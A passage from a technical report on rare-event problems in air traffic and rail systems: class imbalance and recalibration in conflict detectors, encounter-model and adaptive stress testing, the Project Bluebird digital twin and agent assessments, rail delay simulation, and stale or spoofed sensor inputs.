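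The same arithmetic governs the alerts. Recall is the share of real conflicts that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real conflicts:

recall = true alerts / (true alerts + missed conflicts)

precision = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

If 1 pair in 10,000 is a conflict, a million pairs contain 100 conflicts. A detector with 95 per cent recall finds 95 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe pairs, it produces 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 10,094 alerts are then real conflicts, a precision of 0.94 per cent. To reach 50 per cent precision at the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,500 safe pairs.

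Accuracy, the share of all pairs that the detector classifies correctly, does not show this. The detector in the example has an accuracy of 99.0 per cent, while one that never alerts has an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

A model's precision in a test with many conflicts is a poor guide to its precision in a sector with few. In *Predicting Terminal Mid-Air Collisions Through Simulator Experiments of Air Traffic Control*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) had retired controllers handle heavy simulated traffic. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict losses of separation from the number of aircraft in the airspace. The model was right in 85 per cent of 287 test snapshots. The published scores imply that it correctly predicted 126 losses, so at least 44 per cent of the snapshots contained one. The result shows that losses of separation were associated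 with crowding in that simulator, but it gives almost no idea how many false alerts the model would raise on an ordinary day.

### Choosing the alert threshold

With a lower threshold, a detector finds more conflicts but also raises more false alerts. The table uses assumed rates to show how this might look for one detector and a million pairs.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Conflicts missed | False alerts | Precision |
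|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% |

If the cost of each kind of error were known, the best threshold would follow from it. An alert is worth raising when the probability of a conflict, p, satisfies

p > C(false) / (C(false) + C(missed))

where C is the cost of each error. If a missed conflict is 1,000 times as bad as a false alert, the detector should alert at any probability above 0.1 per cent. Such a low threshold looks right for a safety system, but it treats every false alert as a separate, fixed cost. In practice, each one also affects how the controller treats the next.

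At the medium threshold, one scan of the 190 pairs in a 20-aircraft sector raises about two false alerts, while a real conflict turns up about once in 53 scans. More than 99 in 100 alerts are therefore false. Like the rail dispatchers Nguyen and Li discuss, controllers would probably come to check the alerts more slowly or stop checking them. If they stopped, the detector's recall of 95 per cent would be of little use.

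Even a correct alert can be a nuisance if the controller has already planned how to separate the two aircraft. The harm also depends on how long the controller takes to see that an alert is unnecessary. A glance is enough if the aircraft are already flying apart, but a climbing aircraft with an uncertain rate of climb may need closer attention.

### Resampling, class weights and focal loss

Without correction, a model can reach a very low training error by giving every pair a score near zero. Developers can resample the training data to raise the share of conflicts. One way is to discard most of the safe pairs, but this also removes unusual harmless encounters, which are a likely source of false alarms. Another is to repeat the conflicts, but copying 100 conflicts 10,000 times adds no new ones, and the model may memorise them. *Generative Augmentation of Imbalanced Flight Records for Flight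 Diversion Prediction* (Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra, 2026) instead uses artificial records for flight diversions, which are also rare.

Class weights leave the data alone and make errors on conflicts more expensive. For a score s and a label y, the usual training penalty becomes

−[w · y · ln s + (1 − y) · ln(1 − s)]

With w = 9,999, the 100 conflicts in the example count as much in total as the 999,900 safe pairs.

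Focal loss, which comes from research on finding objects in images, reduces the weight of easy cases whatever their class. If q is the score that the model gives to the correct answer, the penalty is

−(1 − q)^γ · ln q

With γ = 2, focal loss multiplies the usual penalty by 0.0001 for a pair that the model already classifies with q = 0.99, and by 0.25 for a doubtful pair with q = 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on the doubtful pairs, but also on mislabelled pairs, because they look like hard cases.

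### Why the scores need recalibration

A model trained on a balanced sample behaves as if half of all pairs were conflicts. Its score therefore greatly overstates the real probability, and developers have to convert it. If τ is the share of conflicts in the training sample and π the share in real traffic, the real probability is

p = (s · π/τ) / (s · π/τ + (1 − s) · (1 − π)/(1 − τ))

For a score of 0.9 from a balanced sample, τ is 0.5 and π is 0.0001, which gives

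p = 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.09999) ≈ 0.0009

or about 0.09 per cent. In terms of odds, a score of 0.9 means nine to one in a sample where conflicts and safe pairs are equally common. In real traffic the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by nine gives about 1 to 1,111. A display that showed the raw score as "90 per cent" would exaggerate the risk a thousandfold. Under the cost ratio above, this pair should not even trigger an alert, because 0.09 per cent is just below the threshold of 0.1.

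Class weights shift the scores in the same way, and a weight of 9,999 on conflicts needs the same correction as a balanced sample. That correction does not work for focal loss, which distorts the scores differently. With γ = 2, the score that minimises the loss is about 3 per cent for a pair with a real risk of 1 in 10,000. Developers can instead fit a curve from scores to observed frequencies, using a sample with the natural share of conflicts. That sample would need about a million correctly labelled pairs to include 100 conflicts.

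Recalibration does not change the order of the pairs, so it cannot help a model that ranks safe pairs above dangerous ones. The formula also assumes that the conflicts in the training sample resemble those in real traffic, which is doubtful when developers have created the training conflicts by shifting flights in time.

### The Madrid detectors

High accuracy can hide a detector's weaknesses, as the static Madrid detector shows. Its developers used class weights and tested it on all aircraft pairs and on a subset of closer encounters.

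| Pairs in the sample | Situations of interest | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 96.1% | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| Those crossing within 20 miles and 1,000 feet | 35% | 82.3% | 71.5% | 76.0% |

On the full sample, the model missed a third of the situations of interest and was barely more accurate than a detector that never alerted, which would have been right 95 per cent of the time. The subset gave better precision, but the figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 12 per cent, against 2.4 per cent for all pairs. The safe pairs in the subset were harder to classify because the aircraft in each had come fairly close to each other. The subset was also selected by how near the aircraft passed, which nobody knows for certain when one of them enters the sector. Pérez-Castán and colleagues concluded that such predictors could not serve in safety-critical systems.

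Results for a second detector looked far better, with recall and precision both at 99 per cent. In *Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques*, Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues (2022) used XGBoost, one of the methods RIDE tested on train delays. The detector made a new prediction at every time step, which gave 2,841,803 samples from 60,469 aircraft pairs. Again, 5 per cent were situations of interest, and class weights compensated for the imbalance. A companion model estimated the minimum distance between the aircraft with a root mean squared error of 3.3 miles.

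Part of the improvement probably came from adding predicted trajectories to the inputs. The developers also split the samples randomly between training and validation, which may have helped. Each pair contributed 47 samples on average, and if snapshots of the same encounter, seconds apart, fell on both sides of the split, the training data already contained most of what the model was supposed to predict.

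The precision would be much lower in real traffic, even if the model performed just as well there. At a base rate of 5 per cent, the reported scores correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 0.05 per cent. If only 1 pair in 10,000 were positive, the same detector would find 99 of every 100 positive pairs and raise about 530 false alerts for every 100 such pairs. Its precision would then be about 16 per cent, which would still be a good result but is far below 99 per cent.

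Pérez-Castán and colleagues also found that the errors grew as two aircraft neared their closest approach, although predictions should improve then because less can change in the time that remains. For one pair, the error in the predicted distance jumped by up to 8 miles from one prediction to the next. The classification changed at least once for 20.6 per cent of pairs, so a controller would have seen some alerts appear and vanish. The researchers found no clear cause, but they suspected the uneven spread of samples over time, since many pairs were at their closest on entering the sector and then flew apart. They suggested averaging several predictions to steady the output, but that would also delay a correct change from safe to dangerous.

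They then tried raising an alert only when both models agreed. The rule was right 99.9 per cent of the time, by their account, but missed 16 per cent of the real situations of interest. Only 4.5 per cent of the missed cases were conflicts under the 5-mile standard, or about 7 in every 1,000 situations of interest. They also claim that the rule cut missed and false alerts combined to 0.1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the 16 per cent. The 99.9 per cent looks like the rule's precision, which came with a large loss of recall.

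### ENAIRE's classifier of past events

Spain's air navigation provider, ENAIRE, has used a learned classifier for a related but easier task. Its monitoring tool, PERSEO, searches recorded traffic for losses of separation so that ENAIRE can report them. Many of the events it finds are artefacts. Aircraft report their altitude to the nearest 100 feet, so if one of two aircraft cruising 1,000 feet apart briefly reports 100 feet too low or too high, the record may show them only 900 feet apart.

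Verdonk Gallego, Xia and colleagues, in *Increasing the Detection Performance of Genuine Separation Minima Infringements with XGBOOST*, trained a model to distinguish genuine separation infringements from false ones. The inputs included the duration of the event, whether the aircraft were converging, and how much the separation varied in the 30 seconds before and after the closest approach. Because the last input requires data from after the closest approach, the classifier could not have given a warning. ENAIRE's safety team supplied a list of genuine events that was skewed towards serious incidents, and the developers added a balanced sample that they had labelled by hand.

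On 300 new cases, the classifier found 96.5 per cent of the genuine events, the same as the older filters. The false-alarm rate fell from 30.5 to 3.8 per cent. Precision rose from 73.1 to 95.8 per cent, so safety analysts had to discard about one flagged case in 25 instead of one in three or four. Judging by these percentages, about 140 of the cases were genuine and the classifier missed five of them.

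The result is solid for its purpose, because analysts can still see every candidate event and adjust the threshold themselves. But it depends on the share of candidates that are genuine. If that share were only 5 per cent, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 57 per cent.

### A return to projected trajectories

The Madrid group's newer tool detects conflicts by calculation instead of with a learned detector. In *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant for controllers whose detection module calculates the separation between predicted trajectories up to 15 minutes ahead. They wanted controllers to be able to interpret the tool, and argue that opaque advice undermines controllers' trust. The tool still reports situations of interest as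 well as conflicts, because controllers also want to know about aircraft that will pass close to the separation minimum.

Pérez-Castán and colleagues tried the tool on a subset of Swiss flights from 4 July 2025, again with altered entry times, and showed it to controllers in Malmö that November. The paper presents worked cases but leaves requirements for false and missed alerts to later work, so nobody can yet compare the tool's error rates with those of the learned detectors. They say the tool's main limit is the accuracy of the trajectory predictions, because worse predictions shorten the useful warning time.

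This design avoids much of the imbalance problem, even if a learned component supplies the trajectories. Every flight shows how an aircraft moves, whether or not it involves a conflict, so a trajectory model has plenty of training data. Controllers' interventions still cause a problem, because the recorded flights include the turns they ordered. A model that learns those turns as normal behaviour may predict a turn that avoids a conflict before any controller has ordered it, and the detector would then give no warning.

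## How rare events are simulated for training and testing

The shortage of conflicts affects testing as well as training. To show that a system rarely fails, developers need either an enormous amount of real traffic or a simulator that produces dangerous situations on demand. Simulation is much faster, but its results depend on how closely the simulated events resemble real ones.

### Why waiting for real failures takes too long

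Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Even if the static Madrid detector had made no errors on any of its 7,116 trajectories, that result would only have supported a claim of fewer than 1 failure in about 2,370 flights.

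Showing a failure rate below one per ten million flight hours takes 30 million flight hours without a failure. A sector with ten aircraft in it day and night produces 87,600 flight hours a year, so a trial there would last more than 340 years. A trial across a hundred such sectors would take about three and a half years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, and a major change to the software would restart the count.

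If a safety target like this applies to the whole system, including controllers and safety nets, a conflict detector does not have to meet it alone. But its developers then have to show how often the other layers would catch its failures, and those cases are also rare.

### Encounter models

Developers of collision avoidance equipment save time by simulating only the moments when two aircraft come close. An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft move at those moments. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* describes one built from data from more than 120 radar sensors across the United States. The model uses Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of one variable depends on others, such as how likely a certain climb rate is at a given altitude and speed.

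The simulator first draws a starting position, speed and heading for each aircraft. It then draws their turns, climbs and changes of speed as the encounter unfolds, while the equipment under test issues its advice and simulated pilots respond. After many encounters, the developers count the near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They can convert the result into a rate:

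collisions or near collisions per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × probability of a near collision in an encounter

If an aircraft had one encounter in every 1,000 flight hours and 2 in 10,000 encounters ended in a near collision, there would be 2 near collisions in every 10 million flight hours. The simulator could skip the 999 uneventful hours between encounters.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) quotes such results for two collision avoidance systems, the established Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) and its successor, ACAS X. The table gives near collisions per 10,000 encounters in three sets of simulated encounters.

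| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory's correlated model | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 410.6 | 187.3 | 54% |

ACAS X did better in all three sets, which is good evidence that it is the safer system. The absolute risk is much less certain, since it differs about a hundredfold between the first set and the third. An estimate of the risk on real flights therefore depends on which set is closest to real traffic.

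No single model covers all traffic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2008) built the correlated model for encounters in which air traffic control would probably intervene beforehand, and separate models for aircraft without transponders and for pairs flying under visual rules. The models also reflect the airspace where the radar data was collected. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Sense and Avoid Modeling and Simulation, focusing on Airspace Encounter Models* (2025) lists recent extensions to small drones, urban air taxis and the airspace around airports. Until someone extends the models to a new kind of traffic, a test can use millions of encounters and still leave that traffic out.

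### Importance sampling

Most encounters drawn from a realistic model are harmless, so plain random sampling still wastes much of the computing time. Importance sampling draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then gives each one less weight. Let p(x) be the real probability of encounter x, q(x) the probability with which the simulator draws it, and f(x) equal 1 if it ends in a near collision and 0 otherwise. With n simulated encounters, the estimated risk is

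(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If one aircraft turns late towards the other in 1 encounter in 1,000, and near collisions happen only in 2 per cent of these late turns, the true risk is 2 in 100,000 encounters. A plain sample of 100,000 encounters would contain about two near collisions, but could easily contain none or four.

If the simulator instead draws late turns half the time, 100,000 runs include about 50,000 late turns and about 1,000 near collisions. Each near collision counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so together they count as 2, and the estimate is again 2 in 100,000. The standard error falls from about 70 per cent of the estimate to 3 per cent.

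The method is less reliable when the developers have overlooked a source of danger. Suppose an altimeter fault also causes a near collision in 1 ordinary encounter in 100,000, which raises the true risk to 3 in 100,000. The simulator now draws only 50,000 ordinary encounters, and there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them contains the fault. If none does, the estimate stays near 2 in 100,000, and its small standard error makes it look precise. If the fault appears once, that encounter has a weight of about 2 and doubles the estimate.

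Developers can also train a conflict detector on the additional dangerous encounters, but they then need to recalibrate its scores, as they would after any training on data with artificially frequent conflicts.

### Adaptive stress testing

With adaptive stress testing, the developers do not have to guess where the danger lies. A search program controls the random events in the simulator and looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by one of the pilots, and receives a reward equal to the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. At the end of the run it receives a fixed bonus R if there was a failure. If there was none, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance d, the aircraft's distance at their closest point. The total is

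Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R after a failure, or Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d otherwise

where xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ the state of the simulator. The penalty guides the search towards closer encounters before it has found any failure. With a large enough bonus, any path to failure beats any safe one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best score then goes to the most likely failure. A path that requires one event with a chance of 1 in 10,000 scores −9.2 before the bonus. Three events with a chance of 1 in 10 each score −6.9, so the search prefers them.

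Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a reinforcement-learning method that runs many simulations and spends more of them on the early choices that have scored well. Because the search only has to control the simulator's random number seed, it can test software whose internal workings are hidden, as they were in the ACAS X prototypes that the FAA supplied. The developers of ACAS X computed its logic by optimising against a probabilistic model, so it is not a learned component, but the same search would work on one.

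The simulated sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed a first instruction after exactly five seconds and later ones after three. Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions taken from the Lincoln Laboratory model, and found near collisions from 18 of those positions. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random sampling found no near collisions.

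The starting positions were chosen for their danger and the search then made the encounters more dangerous, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so a pilot who had been above the other aircraft was now below it and began to climb towards it. Other cases, which Lee and colleagues considered extremely unlikely in operation, needed a sudden dive or a pilot who at first did the opposite of the instruction.

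With three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. Some exposed a design weakness. The systems coordinate in pairs, so an aircraft between two others can receive contradictory messages. It normally stays level while the others climb or descend around it. But in those cases, all three aircraft received contradictory messages and had to follow the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

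Lee and colleagues then ran the two systems side by side in 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. They found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. Some of the 28 came from a deliberate compromise in which ACAS X alerts later. This helped to cut the number of alerts by 52 per cent in one set of simulated encounters, but it leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

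A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, and any failure it finds is only as plausible as the model of the disturbances. The simulator left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the first instruction. Real pilots get these alerts, so they would probably make fewer of the sudden manoeuvres that caused some of the failures.

### Project Bluebird's digital twin

Testing automated controllers requires simulating whole sectors as well as pairs of aircraft. The most detailed public example comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air navigation provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's model of the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre. The model draws on records of more than 20 million flights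 since 2016.

A user chooses one or more sectors to simulate, and the digital twin replays recorded traffic everywhere else. When an aircraft enters a simulated sector, a learned model takes over its movement. The model uses the energy equations of BADA, a standard model of aircraft performance, but samples the aircraft's speed, thrust and drag from patterns in past flights. Two aircraft of the same type with the same instructions can therefore descend differently. The agent under test receives a wind forecast but not the "true" wind that the simulated aircraft fly through.

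The digital twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed. With ten aircraft in the sector, simulating 30 million flight hours would take one computer nearly seven years, or a hundred computers 25 days. That makes the simulation time practical, but a run without failures would only show that failures are rare in the twin.

Pepper and colleagues tested the learned model on descents of the Boeing 737-800, the most common type in this airspace, in one week of July 2019. For this test they used the model's most likely prediction instead of random samples. The average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA, and the error in airspeed was 17 knots, compared with 23. But if an error of 566 feet per minute continued in the same direction, the predicted altitude would be wrong by 1,000 feet, the separation minimum, in less than two minutes.

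The distributions of descent time in the random samples and in real descents differed by about 32 seconds, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, and by at most 16 percentage points in cumulative probability. These figures describe the distributions as a whole, so they do not show whether the slowest or steepest descents, which could produce unexpected conflicts, are about as frequent in the twin as in reality. The simulated speed profiles were also smoother than the recorded ones, so the twin may contain too few abrupt changes.

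The twin represents rare events less well. A user can make the simulated pilots respond late or misunderstand an instruction, but has to set up radio failures, airspace incursions and cabin decompressions by hand. Pepper and colleagues want to automate this. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy, which is how closely the twin matches recorded data, from fidelity, which includes whether it represents everything relevant. By these definitions, the missing emergencies limit the twin's fidelity, even though good results for ordinary descents are evidence of its accuracy. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is assured for its intended use, and present their work as setting out the evidence still needed.

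### AI agents on the trainee controllers' course

Project Bluebird also asked qualified instructors to judge its agents. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the five-month basic course for NATS trainees, which follows the requirements of the British regulator. Agents could practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The test used three 30-minute exercises that the agents had not seen. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report, and a certified assessor then gave a final grade in four areas. The test did not cover radio communication or human factors.

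Hawk follows rules its developers drew up from interviews with experts and training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust planned routes and levels. Neither agent was a learned component, so the trial gives no failure rate for learned controllers, but the same test could show how they fail.

| Agent and test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
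| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

In January, three of Hawk's aircraft failed to reach the levels agreed with neighbouring sectors. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors. The developers changed Hawk's rules to find conflicts and move aircraft into position earlier, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed level. Pepper and colleagues' description of Hawk as close to a passing grade seems generous, because a pass requires a satisfactory grade in every area and Hawk did not get one for safety.

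The safety grades are the most useful result. In their comments on safety, the assessors recorded no loss of separation by either agent, so a program that only counted such losses would have given both full marks. But trainees learn to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft safe even if the controller says nothing more. For example, an aircraft cleared to climb only to 1,000 feet below another will stay separated from it whatever the wind. If the controller instead lets it climb through the other's level because they are predicted to pass 6 miles apart, their safety depends on the prediction. The assessors noted that Hawk failed to ensure separation six times and gave one unsafe clearance, and that Falcon failed to ensure safety in several situations.

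The 3/n rule is an approximation for large n only. The exact formula shows that three exercises without a loss of separation are compatible with a rate of up to 63 per cent. The instructors learned far more from the same 90 minutes because they judged every instruction, whether or not it led to an incident.

Instructors' judgements vary, too. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score 19 runs by trainees and agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the order of the runs. That is well above chance, but instructors could still disagree about a single run. The scores were about as consistent for agents as for trainees.

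The test exercises ran in the twin rather than in the college's simulator. In each exercise, the average difference in aircraft position between the two was at most 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 37 feet vertically. In the worst of the three exercises, about 8 per cent of aircraft exceeded the instructors' tolerance of 2.5 miles or 500 feet, and the developers checked by hand that this had not created or removed conflicts. The agents therefore faced nearly the same test as trainees, but agreement between two simulators is weak evidence that either matches the behaviour of real aircraft.

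### Injecting delays into rail simulators

Rail simulators also need a source of rare events. They can calculate knock-on delays from which trains need the same track, but they cannot predict a primary delay, such as one caused by a door fault. Developers therefore inject primary delays at random. In *Primary Delay Injection Models*, Peter (2025) improved this step for a simulator of the Austrian network.

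Developers must first identify the primary delays, because records usually give only the total delay. Schwab, Rößler and colleagues developed a method for this in *Validation and Quantification of Possible Model Extensions for a Railway Operations Model*. According to Peter, their method counts a delay as secondary if another train was occupying the next station or section of track, or if a locomotive arrived late from its previous service. All other delays count as primary. The developers then fit a probability distribution to the primary delays. The simulation draws a delay from this distribution for each stop and each run between two stations, and calculates the effects on other trains.

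The choice of distribution largely determines how often long delays occur in a simulation. RailSys, a widely used simulator, uses the exponential distribution by default. If delays average 5 minutes, an exponential distribution makes about 1 in 160,000 of them longer than an hour. A log-normal distribution with the same average and a longer tail (σ = 1.2) makes about 1 in 260 that long. Peter found that two long-tailed distributions, the log-normal and the Pareto, fitted the Austrian data best. His most successful model used decision trees to adjust the distribution to each event.

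A generator can fit ordinary delays well and still miss extreme ones if the data it is fitted to contain few of them. Peter's data covered only two consecutive days in December 2022. He also cites a study of a 1,096-kilometre railway line in which Wen and colleagues discarded all delays over 90 minutes because they seemed randomly distributed. That may be reasonable for studying normal operation, but a generator fitted to the remaining data will rarely produce the disruptions in which delay predictors fail.

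Drawing each train's delay independently can also make simultaneous delays too rare in the simulation, even when the distribution for each train is right. Suppose 20 trains each have a 1 per cent chance of a long primary delay on any given day. If the delays are independent, the chance that at least ten trains have one on the same day is about 2 in a million billion. Suppose instead that a storm comes on 1 day in 200 and delays each train with a probability of 80 per cent, while the risk on other days is 0.6 per cent. Each train's average risk is still 1 per cent, but ten or more trains now have long delays on the same day nearly twice a year.

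Peter notes that the usual assumption of independent and identically distributed inputs may not reflect real conditions. Running more simulations does not help if the generator treats every delay as independent. Some programs calculate the distribution of delays directly instead of using random runs. Franke, Burkolter and Seybold, in *Improving Rail Network Simulations with Discrete Distributions in OnTime*, do this by convolution, which combines the distributions of successive delays. This is faster, but a simple convolution is exact only for independent delays, so it also fails to account for delays with a shared cause, such as a storm.

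One remedy is to simulate the common cause of the delays first. The generator would sample whether a storm occurs, where it is and how long it lasts, and then sample the delays of all affected trains from distributions that fit those conditions. Developers cannot estimate how often storms occur from two days of records, so they would need years of weather and disruption data. They could also replay recorded disruptions, although there are few of them and each happened under the timetable in use at the time.

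The choice also affects any delay predictor trained on simulated data. Viehauser (2024), in *Simulation Based Disaggregation of Train Delay*, warns that synthetic data can lead to overfitting. If the simulation generates delays independently, a predictor would learn that delays on one line are unrelated to delays on another 50 kilometres away unless trains or locomotives run between them. On the day of a storm, it would then treat the first fallen tree as an isolated fault and forecast normal running everywhere else.

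## How stale and false inputs become wrong predictions and wrong decisions

Learned components are usually tested on complete, up-to-date data. In service, their data comes from radars, aircraft transmitters, track equipment and other computers, which can send data late, stop sending it or send false data. Even a well-trained model will then make wrong predictions, often with no sign of the error in its output.

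Four faults can cause wrong predictions and decisions. Late data was right when the sensor measured it but arrives after the situation has changed. Frozen data is an old value that keeps reappearing as if it were new. Plausible but false data was never right but lies within the normal range. A stale model receives correct inputs but applies patterns that no longer hold, for example because the timetable has changed.

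| Fault | Example | Wrong prediction | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late data | A radar position is 12 seconds old | An aircraft at 480 knots appears 1.6 miles behind its true position | The controller turns it too late |
| Frozen data | Train reports stop at 09:59 | Punctual trains appear several minutes late | The dispatcher changes the order of trains without need |
| Plausible but false data | An aircraft reports a position miles from its true one | A real conflict disappears, or a false one appears | The controller does nothing, or orders a needless turn |
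| Stale model | A new timetable allows more time on one section of line | The model still forecasts the old delay there | The dispatcher gives the train's path to another |

### How late positions affect conflict detection

A radar measures an aircraft's position once per antenna rotation, which typically takes 10 to 12 seconds for the long-range radars that cover en-route traffic and 4 or 5 seconds for those near airports. With ADS-B, aircraft broadcast their positions about twice a second, although ground systems may pass on fewer updates. Processing and transmission add further delay.

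Two aircraft flying head-on at 480 knots each close 3.2 nautical miles in 12 seconds. A detector that treated 12-second-old positions as current would overstate the distance between the aircraft by that amount, nearly two thirds of the 5-nautical-mile separation minimum. Tracking software corrects for this by multiplying each aircraft's last known velocity by the age of the data and adding the result to its last position. This removes the error if both aircraft fly straight at a constant speed.

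Projection works less well in a turn. If an aircraft begins to turn just after its last update, the error after t seconds is approximately

½ · g · tan(φ) · t²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ the angle of bank. At 25 degrees of bank, the error is about 0.2 miles after 12 seconds, 1.1 miles after 30 and 4.3 miles after 60. (The formula slightly overstates the last figure, because by then an aircraft at 480 knots has turned through 64 degrees.) Five times the delay therefore produces almost 25 times the error. Climbs have a similar problem. If an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute levels off just after an update, its projected altitude is 400 feet too high after 12 seconds and 2,000 feet too high after a minute.

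These errors affect aircraft that have just changed course or level, often because a controller told them to. A detector working from late data may therefore keep reporting a conflict that the controller has already resolved, or miss a new one created by the change.

Without projection, a difference in age between two aircraft's data can do more harm than the age itself. In the earlier example, aircraft A flew east and B north, both at 480 knots, with a closest approach of 2.8 miles. If both positions are 30 seconds old, the detector still calculates 2.8 miles but expects the closest approach 30 seconds too late. If A's position is 30 seconds old and B's is current, A appears 4 miles behind its true position. The detector then calculates a closest approach of 5.7 miles and misses the conflict. A difference of about 23 seconds is enough to hide this conflict, and a radar that updates every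 12 seconds exceeds that when it fails to detect one of the aircraft twice in a row.

### Coasted and frozen tracks

When a radar misses an aircraft, the tracking software usually keeps estimating its position from its last known velocity for a limited time. Controllers call the result a coasted track, and their displays normally mark it. A learned component may not receive that mark. For example, the features that described each aircraft in the static Madrid detector did not show how old the values were. A model with such inputs cannot distinguish a coasted track from an aircraft flying at constant velocity.

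A track can freeze when a faulty connection keeps resending an aircraft's last position with a new time stamp. After a minute, an aircraft flying at 480 knots is 8 nautical miles from its displayed position. The software cannot correct this by projecting the position forward, because the new time stamp makes the data look current. The fault is easy to detect if the message also contains a ground speed, since an aircraft reported at 480 knots should not stay in one place. But a learned model may not make this comparison if its training data did not include frozen tracks.

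### Jamming and spoofing

ADS-B positions come from the aircraft's own satellite navigation receiver, so they are only as reliable as the satellite signals. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the trade association of air navigation providers, distinguishes two kinds of deliberate interference. Jamming drowns out the signals, so the receiver can't calculate its position. Aircraft systems generally detect this and often alert the crew. Spoofing uses counterfeit signals, which can make the receiver calculate a false position or time. Neither current avionics nor air traffic systems detect spoofing automatically, and its effects can continue after the counterfeit signals have stopped.

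Interference has become common in some regions. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, that Russian jamming and spoofing had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* adds that interference affected an average of 27.4 per cent of flights in the region in April. Interference is typically most severe near conflict zones, but EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says it can also affect navigation well beyond them. EASA (2026) updated its safety bulletin on the problem in July after an analysis of recent incidents.

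The reported trend depends on what people count. The airlines' association, IATA (2026), gives 39.9 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025, a rise of 43 per cent in two years, nearly all of it in the first. But RTÉ reports that IATA's latest safety report found an increase of 193 per cent over the same two years, across regions including Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The two figures cover different regions, and a count of lost signals may also miss spoofing, since a spoofed receiver can still show a position.

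Counts of the aircraft affected by a single GPS disruption can differ widely, as they did in November 2026. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that a tracking website registered disruption to around fifty aircraft for about 20 minutes. Dutch air traffic control confirmed reports from seven, but that figure covered only flights to Schiphol. It considered jamming the likely cause. All seven landed safely using other navigation systems, and air traffic control said there had been no risk to safety.

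Spoofing can be harder to deal with. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites an FAA guide that describes map shifts, in which the aircraft's displayed position moves miles from its actual flight path. False positions also reach other equipment. CANSO describes an incident in April 2024 in which an aircraft had clearance to land and was turning to line up with the runway in clear weather when its ground proximity warning sounded at 1,800 feet. The crew abandoned the landing and climbed without clearance to 6,500 feet, although the published missed-approach procedure ended at 2,000. There was no other aircraft above.

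The crew's decision was reasonable if the warning was real. But repeated false warnings can lead crews to ignore real ones. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt he feared pilots might become desensitised and lose trust in critical safety systems.

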